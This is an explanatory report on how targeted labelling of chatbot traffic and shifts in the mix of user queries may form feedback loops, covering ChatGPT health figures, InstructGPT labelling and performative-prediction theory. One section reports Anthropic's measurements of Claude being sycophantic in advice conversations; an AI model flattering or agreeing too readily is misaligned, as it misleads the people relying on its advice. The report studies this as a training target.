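# Feedback loops between targeted labelling and changing chatbot queries

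## How queries steer labelling, and how labelling could steer queries

Companies that run chatbots have people write model answers, compare answers and grade them, then use the results to train and test the next version. This work, called labelling, is slow and expensive, so developers tend to look first at the query mix, which is the share of each kind of request in the chatbot's traffic over a stated period. They then label where questions are common, where answers are poor, or where a bad answer would do most harm, a practice known as targeted labelling. Once a developer has labelled according to this mix and released a better model, the mix may have changed, perhaps because of the better model, leaving labels that fit the questions people used to ask.

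### One case: health questions in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published figures for nearly every step of this process in health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported in January that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times in two years. By June, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), noting where an answer missed context, sounded too confident or should have sent the person to a doctor. In May, OpenAI gave all free users a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant. By mid-June, the rate at which automatic monitors flagged possible factual problems in live health answers had fallen by 71% in two months. On 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of people asking about health each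 week above 300 million.

That may be a complete feedback loop, but the numbers are far from enough to establish it. ChatGPT's total user base was also growing. Ammon News gives it 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) puts the total close to a billion by late July. People asking about health were therefore between 26% and 29% of users in January and about 30% in July. If the January share had stayed the same, user growth alone would have raised their number from 230 million to between 256 and 288 million, which is more than a third of the increase and possibly four fifths of it. These are also counts of people. Someone who asks one health question among fifty others counts the same as someone who asks only about health, so the health share of queries could have changed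 by more or less than the share of users.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the timing whether the growth came before or after the better answers. OpenAI was still citing the 230 million figure in June, after the new model's release, but Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* dates it to January. The 71% figure compares two samples of live traffic, so a shift towards easier health questions would lower the rate of flagged answers even if the model had not changed. OpenAI credits general advances in its models as well as the physicians' work, and Search Engine Journal noted that the company had published none of the results for outside review.

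### What labels are and how they train a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. About 40 contractors did three kinds of labelling.

Labellers wrote answers. Training on a written answer makes the model more likely to produce similar text after similar prompts.

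Labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). A separate model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score any answer. The gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a labeller would prefer. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means about a 73% chance that the labeller would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then had the chatbot answer many more prompts and adjusted it towards the answers that scored well.

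To test the model, labellers also graded single answers from 1 to 7 and marked yes or no for faults such as invented facts. All three forms of labelling are still in use. The clinicians who worked on ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress wrote ideal responses, compared models and rated answers for safety, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

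Training the chatbot against the reward model requires prompts but no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, all from users. An old sample of queries can therefore enter training twice, once in the prompts that people labelled and again in the prompts used at this stage.

### Three links

A loop exists only if the mix of queries guides labelling, the labels change the model, and the changed model alters who uses the chatbot or what they ask. Even without a loop, labels may go out of date for other reasons.

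How the mix directs effort is easiest to see in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, found about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted personal advice and measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or flattered too readily. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Anthropic chose relationships for training, because the topic was common enough to contain the most sycophantic conversations in absolute terms. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, and 12% times 25% is 3% of the total; spirituality would have needed a share of about 8% to overtake it. A modest drift in the mix can therefore change which problem comes first. (Anthropic built its training data from invented scenarios and had another copy of Claude grade the answers,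 so this was targeting without human labels. The arithmetic would be the same with them.)

Developers can also prioritize queries by potential harm rather than volume. OpenAI estimates that roughly 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and it enlisted clinicians for these cases because of the harm a bad answer could do. When developers prioritize this way, a change in the mix of queries should have less effect on which ones get attention.

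The best supported of the three links is that labels change models, and Ouyang and colleagues have evidence on whether the source of the questions matters. They trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks. They compared each with a baseline trained on written answers to about 13,000 prompts from users and labellers. On users' own prompts, labellers preferred the FLAN version to the baseline only 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%. The public collections are weighted towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of users' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The answers also differed in style, so the gap cannot be due entirely to the mix of tasks.

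Labels for one kind of query can also improve answers to other kinds. InstructGPT could answer questions about code, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data contained very little of either. After Anthropic's work on relationship advice, sycophancy also fell in other areas of advice. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused this, because much else changes between models and it has no counterfactual. If such spillover is large, labels for last year's questions keep much of their value, and the feedback loop matters less.

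Evidence is hardest to get on how a model changes the queries people send it. Ouyang and colleagues noticed one instance. Prompts sent to GPT-3 were mostly not instructions, because users had shaped them to suit a model that continues text, while users of InstructGPT had written their prompts for that model. The team had to test on both sets to be fair to GPT-3. This is good evidence that users fit their wording to the model they are using. It is weaker evidence that the model affects what they ask about, and the people who chose InstructGPT may have differed from those who stayed with GPT-3.

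Labelling the most common queries can create a self-reinforcing loop, since better answers bring more of the same questions, which then receive more labels. Labelling the queries with the worst answers tends to counteract this. For example, if the sycophancy rate in Claude's relationship conversations halved, sycophantic relationship conversations would fall from 3% of all advice conversations to 1.5%. The topic's share of advice conversations would then have to double, to 24%, before it had the same priority for the developer. Formal models of retraining give the conditions under which such a process stabilises.

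### Drift and its causes

Drift is any change in the query mix over time. Model-induced drift is the part that would not have happened if the developer had deployed a different model. Outside drift has other causes, such as school terms, news, tax deadlines or a bad flu season. Only model-induced drift can complete a feedback loop between labelling and queries, so a chart showing that the query mix has changed does not prove that such a loop exists.

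Queries can change because different people are using the assistant (a composition effect) or because the same people are asking for different things (within-user change). The two can't be distinguished from the totals alone.

| | Messages from existing users | Of these, health | Messages from newcomers | Of these, health | Health share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
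| June, if newcomers arrive | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 250 | 30% |
| June, if existing users change | 1,500 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

Both versions of June have 1,500 messages, 450 of them about health. In one, no existing user has changed what they ask about. A developer with sign-up dates can tell the two versions apart, but the dates don't show why the queries changed. Newcomers may have joined because they heard that the answers had improved (model-induced) or because they saw an advertisement (outside). Existing users may have learned to trust the model (model-induced) or caught the flu (outside).

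Both kinds of change appear in real traffic. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that people over 35 had raised their share of ChatGPT messages by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, which could produce a composition effect. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that the share of work-related messages fell mainly because of changes within cohorts of users who signed up in the same period. A later work with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and follows individual users. It found that messages that express something without requesting information or a task grew within users as well as overall.

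Change within a cohort is close to, but not the same as, change within individual users. If the members who used ChatGPT for work stop using it, the cohort's share of work messages falls even if no one else's habits change. Chatterji and colleagues studied only consumer accounts, so if an employee moved to a company account, their work messages would no longer appear in the data.

The causes of change are even harder to identify. Chatterji and colleagues also saw messages per active user rise in every cohort, which they attributed to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities. Growth from better models would be model-induced change. Growth from slow discovery would have continued even with a frozen model, so it counts as outside drift under the definition above. Their records do not separate the two kinds of growth.

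### Labelling lag

Labelling lag is the time between sampling queries for labelling and deploying a model trained on the labels. The developer first draws conversations from the log, removes personal details, and sorts the conversations by topic and by how badly the old model did. Labellers then need instructions and time to write, compare or grade responses. Finally, the developer trains the model, tests it, and releases it, often to some users before others. These stages happen in sequence, so their delays add up, and the query mix can drift during each one.

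Published dates give only a rough idea of how long the loop takes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates an update for conversations about distress to 3 October 2025, seven weeks after the GPT-5 version OpenAI compared it with. Clinicians had supported the work over "the last few months", so some of the labels may be based on traffic from before the earlier version.

A model also has no single lag, because developers keep their old labels. If the two totals for the physicians' health reviews count the same thing, about six sevenths of the reviews that existed in June 2026 dated from January or earlier, and the earliest were more than two years old.

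### Questions that never reach the log

A chatbot's log contains only the questions people chose to ask it. Someone who expects a bad answer asks elsewhere or not at all, so their question never appears in the log. For example, if people have 100 tax questions and 100 cooking questions in a week, and bring the chatbot 10% of the tax questions and 90% of the cooking questions, tax makes up 10% of this traffic. A developer who labels by volume will neglect tax, the tax answers will stay poor, and people will continue not to ask. If the model gets good at tax for some unrelated reason and people start to bring 90% of those questions too, tax's share will rise to half, even though people need to know the same things as before.

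Grading the ten tax questions in the log more carefully does not help much, since people who ask despite low expectations probably differ from those who stay away. Ouyang and colleagues faced this gap when they wanted instructions to train on, because such prompts "weren't often submitted" to GPT-3. Labellers therefore wrote the first ones themselves, inventing some and basing others on the uses people had described when applying for access. Those applicants had described what they hoped to do before they learned from experience what worked.

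Questions can also leave a chatbot's log when users take them to other tools. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may have moved elsewhere. Someone looking only at the log could wrongly conclude that people had lost interest in code.

Other questions reach the chatbot but cannot be used for labelling. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on conversations that use a person's connected medical records or Apple Health data. As more people connect their records, a growing share of the health questions available for training will be ones asked without records, which are probably simpler.

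### Which evidence bears on which link

Developers' documents are the main source on how queries direct labelling, since they record what a company chose to work on and sometimes why. The clearest way to test how labels affect a model is to train two copies on different labels, keep everything else the same, and compare them on the same questions. Usage records show how fast the mix of queries changes and, when combined with sign-up dates, whose questions changed, but they rarely identify a cause on their own.

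Measuring how a model changes the queries it receives requires comparing users who got different models for reasons unrelated to what they wanted to ask. A natural experiment may provide this comparison, for instance when a new version reaches some users earlier because of where they live. Random assignment is better. Half the users get the new model, the other half get the old one, and researchers count what each half asks over the following weeks. But an experiment among existing users detects only changes in their habits. It misses people who sign up because they heard that the answers had improved, since they are responding to the product's reputation, which is the same for both halves.

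## Theories of retraining when the model changes its own users

Model-induced drift can be harmless. If users respond weakly to each new model, a developer who keeps labelling the latest traffic will have labels that match the traffic after a few rounds. If users respond strongly, the same practice can make a topic disappear from the traffic or dominate it. Researchers who study performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts, have derived the threshold between these cases. Their proofs rely on assumptions that a chatbot only partly meets.

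### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) is in use. For a chatbot, D(θ) would include the query mix after a release.

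A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), scores how badly the model does on one piece of data z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The θ appears twice because a new model changes both the answers and the questions. Developers rarely know D(θ), so they cannot minimise this quantity directly. Instead, they retrain by deploying a model, collecting the data that follow, fitting the next model to those data, and deploying again.

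θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data that its own deployment produces. The best point is the model with the lowest performative risk. The two can differ, as a simplified version of the paper's coin example shows. A forecaster states the chance of heads as 0.5 + θ, and the coin responds to the forecast, making the true chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 0.75, because forecasting 0.75 (θ = 0.25) makes the true chance 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the true chance, which rises only to 0.77. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because a coin that lands heads more often is easier to predict.

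A chatbot's performative risk is its average loss over the questions people bring to it, so a developer can lower this risk by improving the answers or by discouraging people with hard questions. The model with the lowest performative risk may therefore be bad for the people who stopped asking.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that a developer need only retrain a model on the data it brings about to test whether it is stable. To confirm that a model is the best one, the developer would have to compare it with every other possible model, each on the data that it would bring about.

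### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < μ/β

Earlier work uses γ where later papers use μ. The sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far.

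The smoothness, β, measures how much changing a data point changes its pull on the parameters during training. The curvature, μ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The more sharply the loss rises, the less a given pull moves the model.

The condition comes from comparing two models over one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the loss gradients used in retraining differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least μ, the retrained models are at most βεd/μ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/μ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. At a factor of 0.5, the distance to that model at least halves each round.

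When users barely respond, it also matters little whether a developer reaches the stable point or the best one, because the two are at most 2Lε/μ apart, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is violated. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. In another, the loss is linear, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however weakly the data respond to the model.

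Labelling budgets add a further difficulty because developers see only a sample of the distribution. The guarantee for samples requires ε to be below half the original limit, and even then retraining only reaches a neighbourhood of the stable point and keeps moving within it. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied how the errors build up. An unlucky sample shifts the model, which alters the next round's data and carries the error into the next model. In their experiments, confidence intervals that allowed only for the current round's sampling error were often too narrow, so they contained the stable point less frequently than they should.

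### A topic's share over several rounds

Suppose a developer gives each topic the same share of labels as it had of the latest traffic. More labels improve a topic's answers, which brings more questions about it. In an example with invented numbers, a topic's share next round is 0.2 plus 0.5 times its share now. The 0.5 is the strength of the response and corresponds to εβ/μ.

| Share next round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Where it ends |
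|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5 × share now | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 − 0.5 × share now | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 × share now − 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.415 | 0.423 | 0.434 | 1 |
| 1.5 × share now − 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.385 | 0.378 | 0.366 | 0 |

With a response of 0.5, the stable share is 0.40, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. The distance to 0.40 halves each round, so a topic that starts at 0.60 falls toward the same level.

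A negative response of the same size also settles at 0.40, but overshoots it first. Something like this could happen if the developer overcorrected by labelling neglected topics too heavily.

With a response of 1.5, a topic with a share of exactly 0.40 stays there, but the smallest disturbance sends it moving further away. A topic that starts one percentage point higher takes over all the traffic in 11 rounds, and one that starts a point lower disappears in 10. The straight-line rule breaks down long before a chatbot receives questions about only one topic, so the result shows only which way the share moves. It also means that a developer who starts with slightly different traffic can end up with a very different product.

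This arithmetic does not show that 0.40 is the right share. Tax's 10% share in the earlier example could be just as stable, even though poor answers kept people from asking.

### Adding drift from outside

The distribution map has no calendar. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, which is false for any chatbot that students use. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore split the data of round t into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not:

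Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the outside distribution, which can change from round to round, and αₜ is its share of the total. Setting αₜ to 0 gives the original theory, and when αₜ is 1 the model has no influence on its data.

The outside part dilutes the response, so one round of retraining now multiplies the distance to that round's stable point by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/μ. In the topic example, suppose half the mix stays at 0.20 whatever the developer does. The next round's share is then half of (0.2 + 0.5 × current share) plus half of 0.20, or 0.2 + 0.25 × current share. The topic's share rises from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.263 and 0.266, and settles near 0.27 instead of 0.40. Dilution can also stabilise the runaway case. If half the mix stays at 0.40, a response of 1.5 becomes 0.75, and the topic's share returns to 0.40 after a disturbance.

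But the outside part can also move, and the stable point moves with it. Lee and Zrnic measure success by regret, which is the total extra loss over all rounds compared with having deployed each round's stable point. For retraining they prove that

regret ≤ L/(1 − γ) × (starting distance + total distance the stable points move)

where γ is the largest value that the multiplying factor can take, which must be below 1, and L now measures how fast performative risk changes with the parameters. If the outside mix stands still, the second term in the brackets is zero and the total regret stays bounded however long the process runs. If the outside mix keeps jumping, the bound grows with every jump.

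Each round of retraining closes part of the old gap between the model and the stable point, but the stable point's latest move opens a new one. If the multiplying factor is 0.25 and the stable point moves by 0.01 a round, the gap settles at no more than about 0.013. If it moves by 0.15 a round, the gap can reach 0.20. Slow drift leaves the developer slightly behind, while fast drift can make recent data misleading. Suppose homework alternates between 10% and 30% of the traffic from one round to the next, for reasons unrelated to the model. A developer who copies the last round is wrong by 20 points, while one who always assumes 20% is wrong by 10. School terms are predictable, so a developer who forecast them could do better than both, but retraining as the theorem defines it does not include forecasting.

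A round runs from one release to the next, so a longer labelling lag gives the outside mix more time to change between rounds, and the same rate of drift produces larger jumps. Measuring how fast real query mixes change requires usage records.

Lee and Zrnic tested the idea in a simulation built on the credit records of 30,000 people. Simulated applicants adjusted some of their features to improve their scores, while a second population ignored the scores. When the researchers redrew the second population's average features at random each round, regret was lower if that population's share faded quickly. When they held those averages fixed, regret was lower if the share faded slowly, and lowest with no responsive applicants. This agrees with the bound, but it isn't evidence about how people respond, because the researchers wrote the applicants' behaviour into the simulation.

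The benchmark so far has been the stable point. Lee and Zrnic also analyse ways to pursue the best point. One deploys slightly different models to two halves of the population and compares the results, much like the randomised tests that software companies already run. But the upper bound on regret grows with the number of parameters, which is in the billions for large language models.

### When badly served people leave

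The distribution map doesn't specify why users respond. One reason is that people stop using a service that works badly for them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models user retention this way. In each round, a group consists of the members who stayed from the previous round plus some newcomers, and the fraction who stay falls as the group's average loss rises. The developer retrains the model each round to minimise the average loss over all current users. A smaller group counts for less in that average, so the next model fits it worse and more of its members leave.

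This can happen even when the groups start out the same size. In one simulation, two such groups each received 1,000 newcomers a round, and a single boundary could classify both accurately. Random fluctuations eventually gave one group slightly more data. On most runs, the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In the run the paper illustrates, that group supplied hardly any of the data by round 500.

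In Hashimoto and colleagues' smallest example, half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the model must give everyone the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the answer they want, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays. With an even split the model answers 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stay. If one group reaches 52%, the answer that minimises average loss moves to 0.04, so 40% of the larger group stay and 34% of the smaller one. If equal numbers of newcomers then join each group, the next split is 52.2 to 47.8. The larger group's lead has grown by a tenth, which is a response of 1.1 in the terms of the topic example. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the split keeps widening until the model serves only one group.

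This depends on the groups competing for the same answer. An even split becomes unstable when helping one group harms the other enough, and the threshold depends on how readily people leave. A chatbot can tell a tax question from a cooking question and answer each separately, so this competition should be weaker than in the example. However, the topics still share a limited supply of labels. If a developer moves graders from tax to cooking, the tax answers may stay poor even though the model has enough capacity for both subjects.

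The proposed remedy is worst-group training, which the researchers carried out through distributionally robust optimisation. The developer minimises average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data, rather than on the data as they stand, within limits set by the smallest group to be protected. In practice, the developer ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, because high losses identify the badly served examples. In the two-group simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% where ordinary retraining failed. Even when one group made up 1% of the data, the model classified 75% of that group's examples correctly.

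Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportion in African-American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 paid online workers. Each worker copied out ten tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, rated the system, and said whether they would keep using it. In projections over repeated rounds, worst-group training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would continue from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell only slightly for Standard American English.

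That is the closest this literature comes to measuring a retention response for a language tool, but it still falls short. The workers did not choose the dialect they typed. Answering yes on a questionnaire is not the same as returning the next day. The researchers also simulated the later rounds because a live experiment would have cost too much.

Worst-group training can also give extra weight to bad data, because mislabelled answers and deliberate abuse have high losses, like poorly served users. A developer who labels wherever the chatbot scores worst similarly risks spending labels on nonsense prompts.

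### When failures turn up where people look

A record can mislead even if no one changes what they do. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area, and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, which makes them more likely to visit that area again.

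Suppose a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. A sensible policy would send about 52% of visits to the second area, but under the urn model all visits eventually go there. When the areas have equal shares of the balls, the second contributes 52% of the new ones. Once it holds 52% of the balls, it contributes more than 52% of the new ones, and its share keeps growing. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split is random and depends on the balls present at the start, so the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

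Ensign and colleagues ran the model with drug-crime records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California. When they compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one received 100% of the visits when it should have received 56.7%. Crime reports from residents reduced the effect because they arrived whether or not police were present, but they did not remove it.

The developer can correct for this by discarding more of the discoveries from areas that police visit more often. If police visit one area 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the developer discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. With this rule, the urn converged to the correct split in the simulations. Survey statisticians achieve the same thing without discarding data, by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to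 its chance of selection.

The policing study did not examine chatbots, so applying it to labelling is an analogy, in which graders are the officers, topics are the areas, and bad answers are the crimes. Suppose graders check 900 health conversations and 100 tax conversations and find bad answers in 10% of the first and 11% of the second. They record 90 health failures and 11 tax failures. A manager who assigns the next round's graders in proportion to those counts will send nearly 90% of them back to health. Dividing each count by the topic's share of the checks gives 100 for health and 110 for tax, so health no longer looks much worse than tax.

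Labels are meant to help fix the failures graders find, which shifts attention elsewhere, whereas the urn model of patrolling includes no such repair. Graders can also sample conversations at random, which takes far fewer resources than patrolling a city at random, and automatic monitors can scan every topic. Anthropic's study of personal advice worked this way. The risk of a feedback loop is greatest for a team that relies on earlier failure reports to decide what to read next.

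The correction also cannot help with a topic that graders never sample, because there are no observations to reweight. Ensign and colleagues assume that a police visit reveals crime at its true rate, and they warn that their remedy may fail if it does not. The equivalent assumption for labelling would fail if graders knew more about cooking than tax.

In the urn model, the mix of recorded failures can swing towards one topic while the query mix and the failure rates stay constant, so such a swing alone is not enough evidence of drift.

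### What keeps strong feedback in check

Until recently, most convergence results covered only cases where users respond weakly to the model. Two 2026 papers study strong responses, and both find that data from outside the loop makes a large difference.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that each outcome combines something the model cannot affect with something it can. On a video site, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the site's own prediction, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If quality contributes 1 and the prediction contributes twice its value, ordinary retraining takes a prediction of 1 to 3, then 7, then 15. A penalty on large predictions stops this growth. With a penalty of 2 in Hardt's equations, the next prediction is one third of (1 + 2 × the current one), which settles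 at 1. The prediction for a video of twice the quality settles at 2. These predictions are poor estimates of true watch times, but they rank the videos correctly, and Hardt proves that a large enough penalty works however strong the feedback is.

His treatment of language models raises a more basic doubt about whether the query mix matters at all. He considers a model that learns the correct distribution of next words separately for every context, from unlimited data. If some contexts become more common and others rarer, the ideal model does not change, as long as every relevant context still appears. For chatbots, this means an out-of-date query mix does harm only where one of those conditions fails, because labels are few, the model has to do worse on one kind of question to do better on another, or some questions have no labels. Labelling budgets are small, so a shortage of labels seems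 common. For a large model with broad labels, though, an old mix could do little harm.

Hardt also calculates how quickly fresh human data corrects a model that otherwise trains on its own output. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and the developer discards older data, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds. Correction is far slower if the developer keeps all the data. With the same 10% of fresh data in each new batch, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. This case is extreme because it assumes that old model-written data always counts as much as all other data, but it suggests that accumulated data can slow correction long after the developer has fixed the source of the error.

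*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses retraining when users' tastes also change. In each round, the model offers several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the picks become training data. Users' preferences also move towards whatever the model typically produces. If the developer trains only on the picks, any distinct type of output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. Each type of output corresponds to one possible ending, and the starting point determines which one occurs.

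If enough of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, retraining converges to the same model from every starting point, though the share needed may be large. Wei and colleagues bound how much one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models, and the bound is never below 6. A proof that relies on it therefore needs selected outputs to make up less than a sixth of the training data. Real systems may well converge with a larger share of selected outputs, because such bounds describe the worst case. In Hardt's mixture, any constant share of fresh data is enough, because no one selects favourites from the model's output.

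These results are about what a model produces, while the loop between labelling and queries is about what people ask. The results apply most directly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. For targeted labelling, the nearest equivalent to outside data is a block of labels that the developer assigns without looking at the traffic. This block lowers the response, just as a fixed outside mix does in the topic example. How large the block should be depends on how harmful stale labels are.

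### How well a chatbot fits the assumptions

Convexity is the assumption that chatbots most plainly violate. The original proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with one lowest point, but a large neural network has many parameter settings that work about equally well, with worse ones in between. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the more natural assumption that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. Users see only the answers, and two networks with different parameters can give the same ones. Common losses are bowl-shaped in the predictions even when they are not in the parameters. This partly answers the objection, but approximate training still doesn't reach the exact minimum that the theory of repeated retraining assumes. Lee and Zrnic call their own conditions on losses and responses "still fairly restrictive".

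A smooth overall response from users is more plausible, at least for small changes to the model. One person may switch abruptly from not trusting a chatbot with tax questions to bringing it all of them. But if millions of people have different thresholds, a slight improvement leads only a few to switch, and the total changes gradually. This argument fails when many people switch at once, for example because a widely shared post convinces them that the chatbot has become good at tax. The overall response then jumps, as in Perdomo and colleagues' example with no stable point.

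Users also remember earlier models, but the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, treats each model as if it were the first one deployed. Someone who got a bad answer last year may not try again, so a good model that follows a bad one could receive different questions than if it had been released first. Later versions of the theory include this memory, and the drifting tastes in Wei and colleagues' model are one example. When users remember, a developer may have to wait several rounds to see the full effect of a release, and a sample taken too early will understate it.

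The largest gap is that the sensitivity may never have been measured for a chatbot. Perdomo and colleagues chose its value in their simulations, as did Lee and Zrnic. Gao and colleagues propose estimating it by deploying slightly altered models and comparing the resulting data. They apply their methods to a system that routes requests among language models, but the feedback there comes from which responses the router samples, not from people changing their questions. The current definition is also impractical because it divides a change in the data by a distance between parameters, which doesn't exist for two chatbots with different architectures. A developer could more usefully measure how far a topic's share of queries moves when its share of the labels rises by one point.

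Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback when nothing else changes. In the topic example, the share goes from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.35. The second increase is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5 and the share will settle at 0.40. He adds that the calculation fails if outside events also change the share. If a news story had added five points in the second round, the developer would have seen 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, calculated a feedback strength of 1, and concluded that the share would never settle.

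## How the mix of ChatGPT queries has changed since 2024

About a fifth of ChatGPT's traffic shifted between topics in the year to mid-2025. This estimate is based on *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which researchers from OpenAI and two universities sorted a sample of consumer messages by topic. OpenAI has continued the count in a public dataset called Signals, which now runs to September 2026. The two sources differ on the size of some changes, and neither can separate the effect of better models from other causes.

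### Sampling and sorting the messages

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. The researchers never read the messages; software removed personal details, and the language model GPT-5 mini then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring or recipes. The model's input included up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a request such as "10 more" makes sense only in context. The researchers grouped the 24 categories into seven topics.

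The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with another chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models, and the two correlated highly. Users who agree to publish their conversations may ask different things from the average ChatGPT user, so accuracy on ChatGPT's own traffic could be higher or lower. Constant error rates do little harm to a measurement of drift. If the model mistakes the same fraction of recipes for how-to advice every month, the measured change in the mix can only be smaller than the true one. Errors that vary over time are worse because they can make the mix appear to change when it hasn't.

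The sample excludes users who opted out of having OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, and business, enterprise and education accounts. It also excludes deleted conversations and those from banned or deactivated accounts. ChatGPT's full traffic therefore probably contains more homework, office work and quick look-ups. Deletions could also distort the trend, since people had more time to delete a conversation from 2024 than one from 2025. The opt-outs matter less for labelling, because a developer who respects them can't use those messages as training data.

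Taking one message from each conversation gives short conversations extra weight. Suppose 100 people each send two messages to get a recipe and another 100 each send ten to edit a letter. Recipes make up 17% of the messages but half of the conversations, so they would make up about half of the sample. A developer who samples conversations for labelling will therefore see a different mix from one who samples messages, even in the same week's traffic.

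### Which topics grew

The table gives the shares that Chatterji and colleagues found. The last two columns are these shares multiplied by the total number of messages a day in June of each year, so they are approximate. The bottom row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Messages a day, 2024 (millions) | Messages a day, 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
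| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 130 | 760 |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 160 | 630 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 60 | 630 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 50 | 130 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | 10 | 180 |
| Self-expression and other | 7% | 11% | 30 | 290 |

"Practical guidance" covers advice tailored to the user, including tutoring, while "seeking information" covers facts, products and recipes that would be the same for anyone. "Multimedia" covers making or analysing images and other media. Its share jumped after new image tools launched in April 2025.

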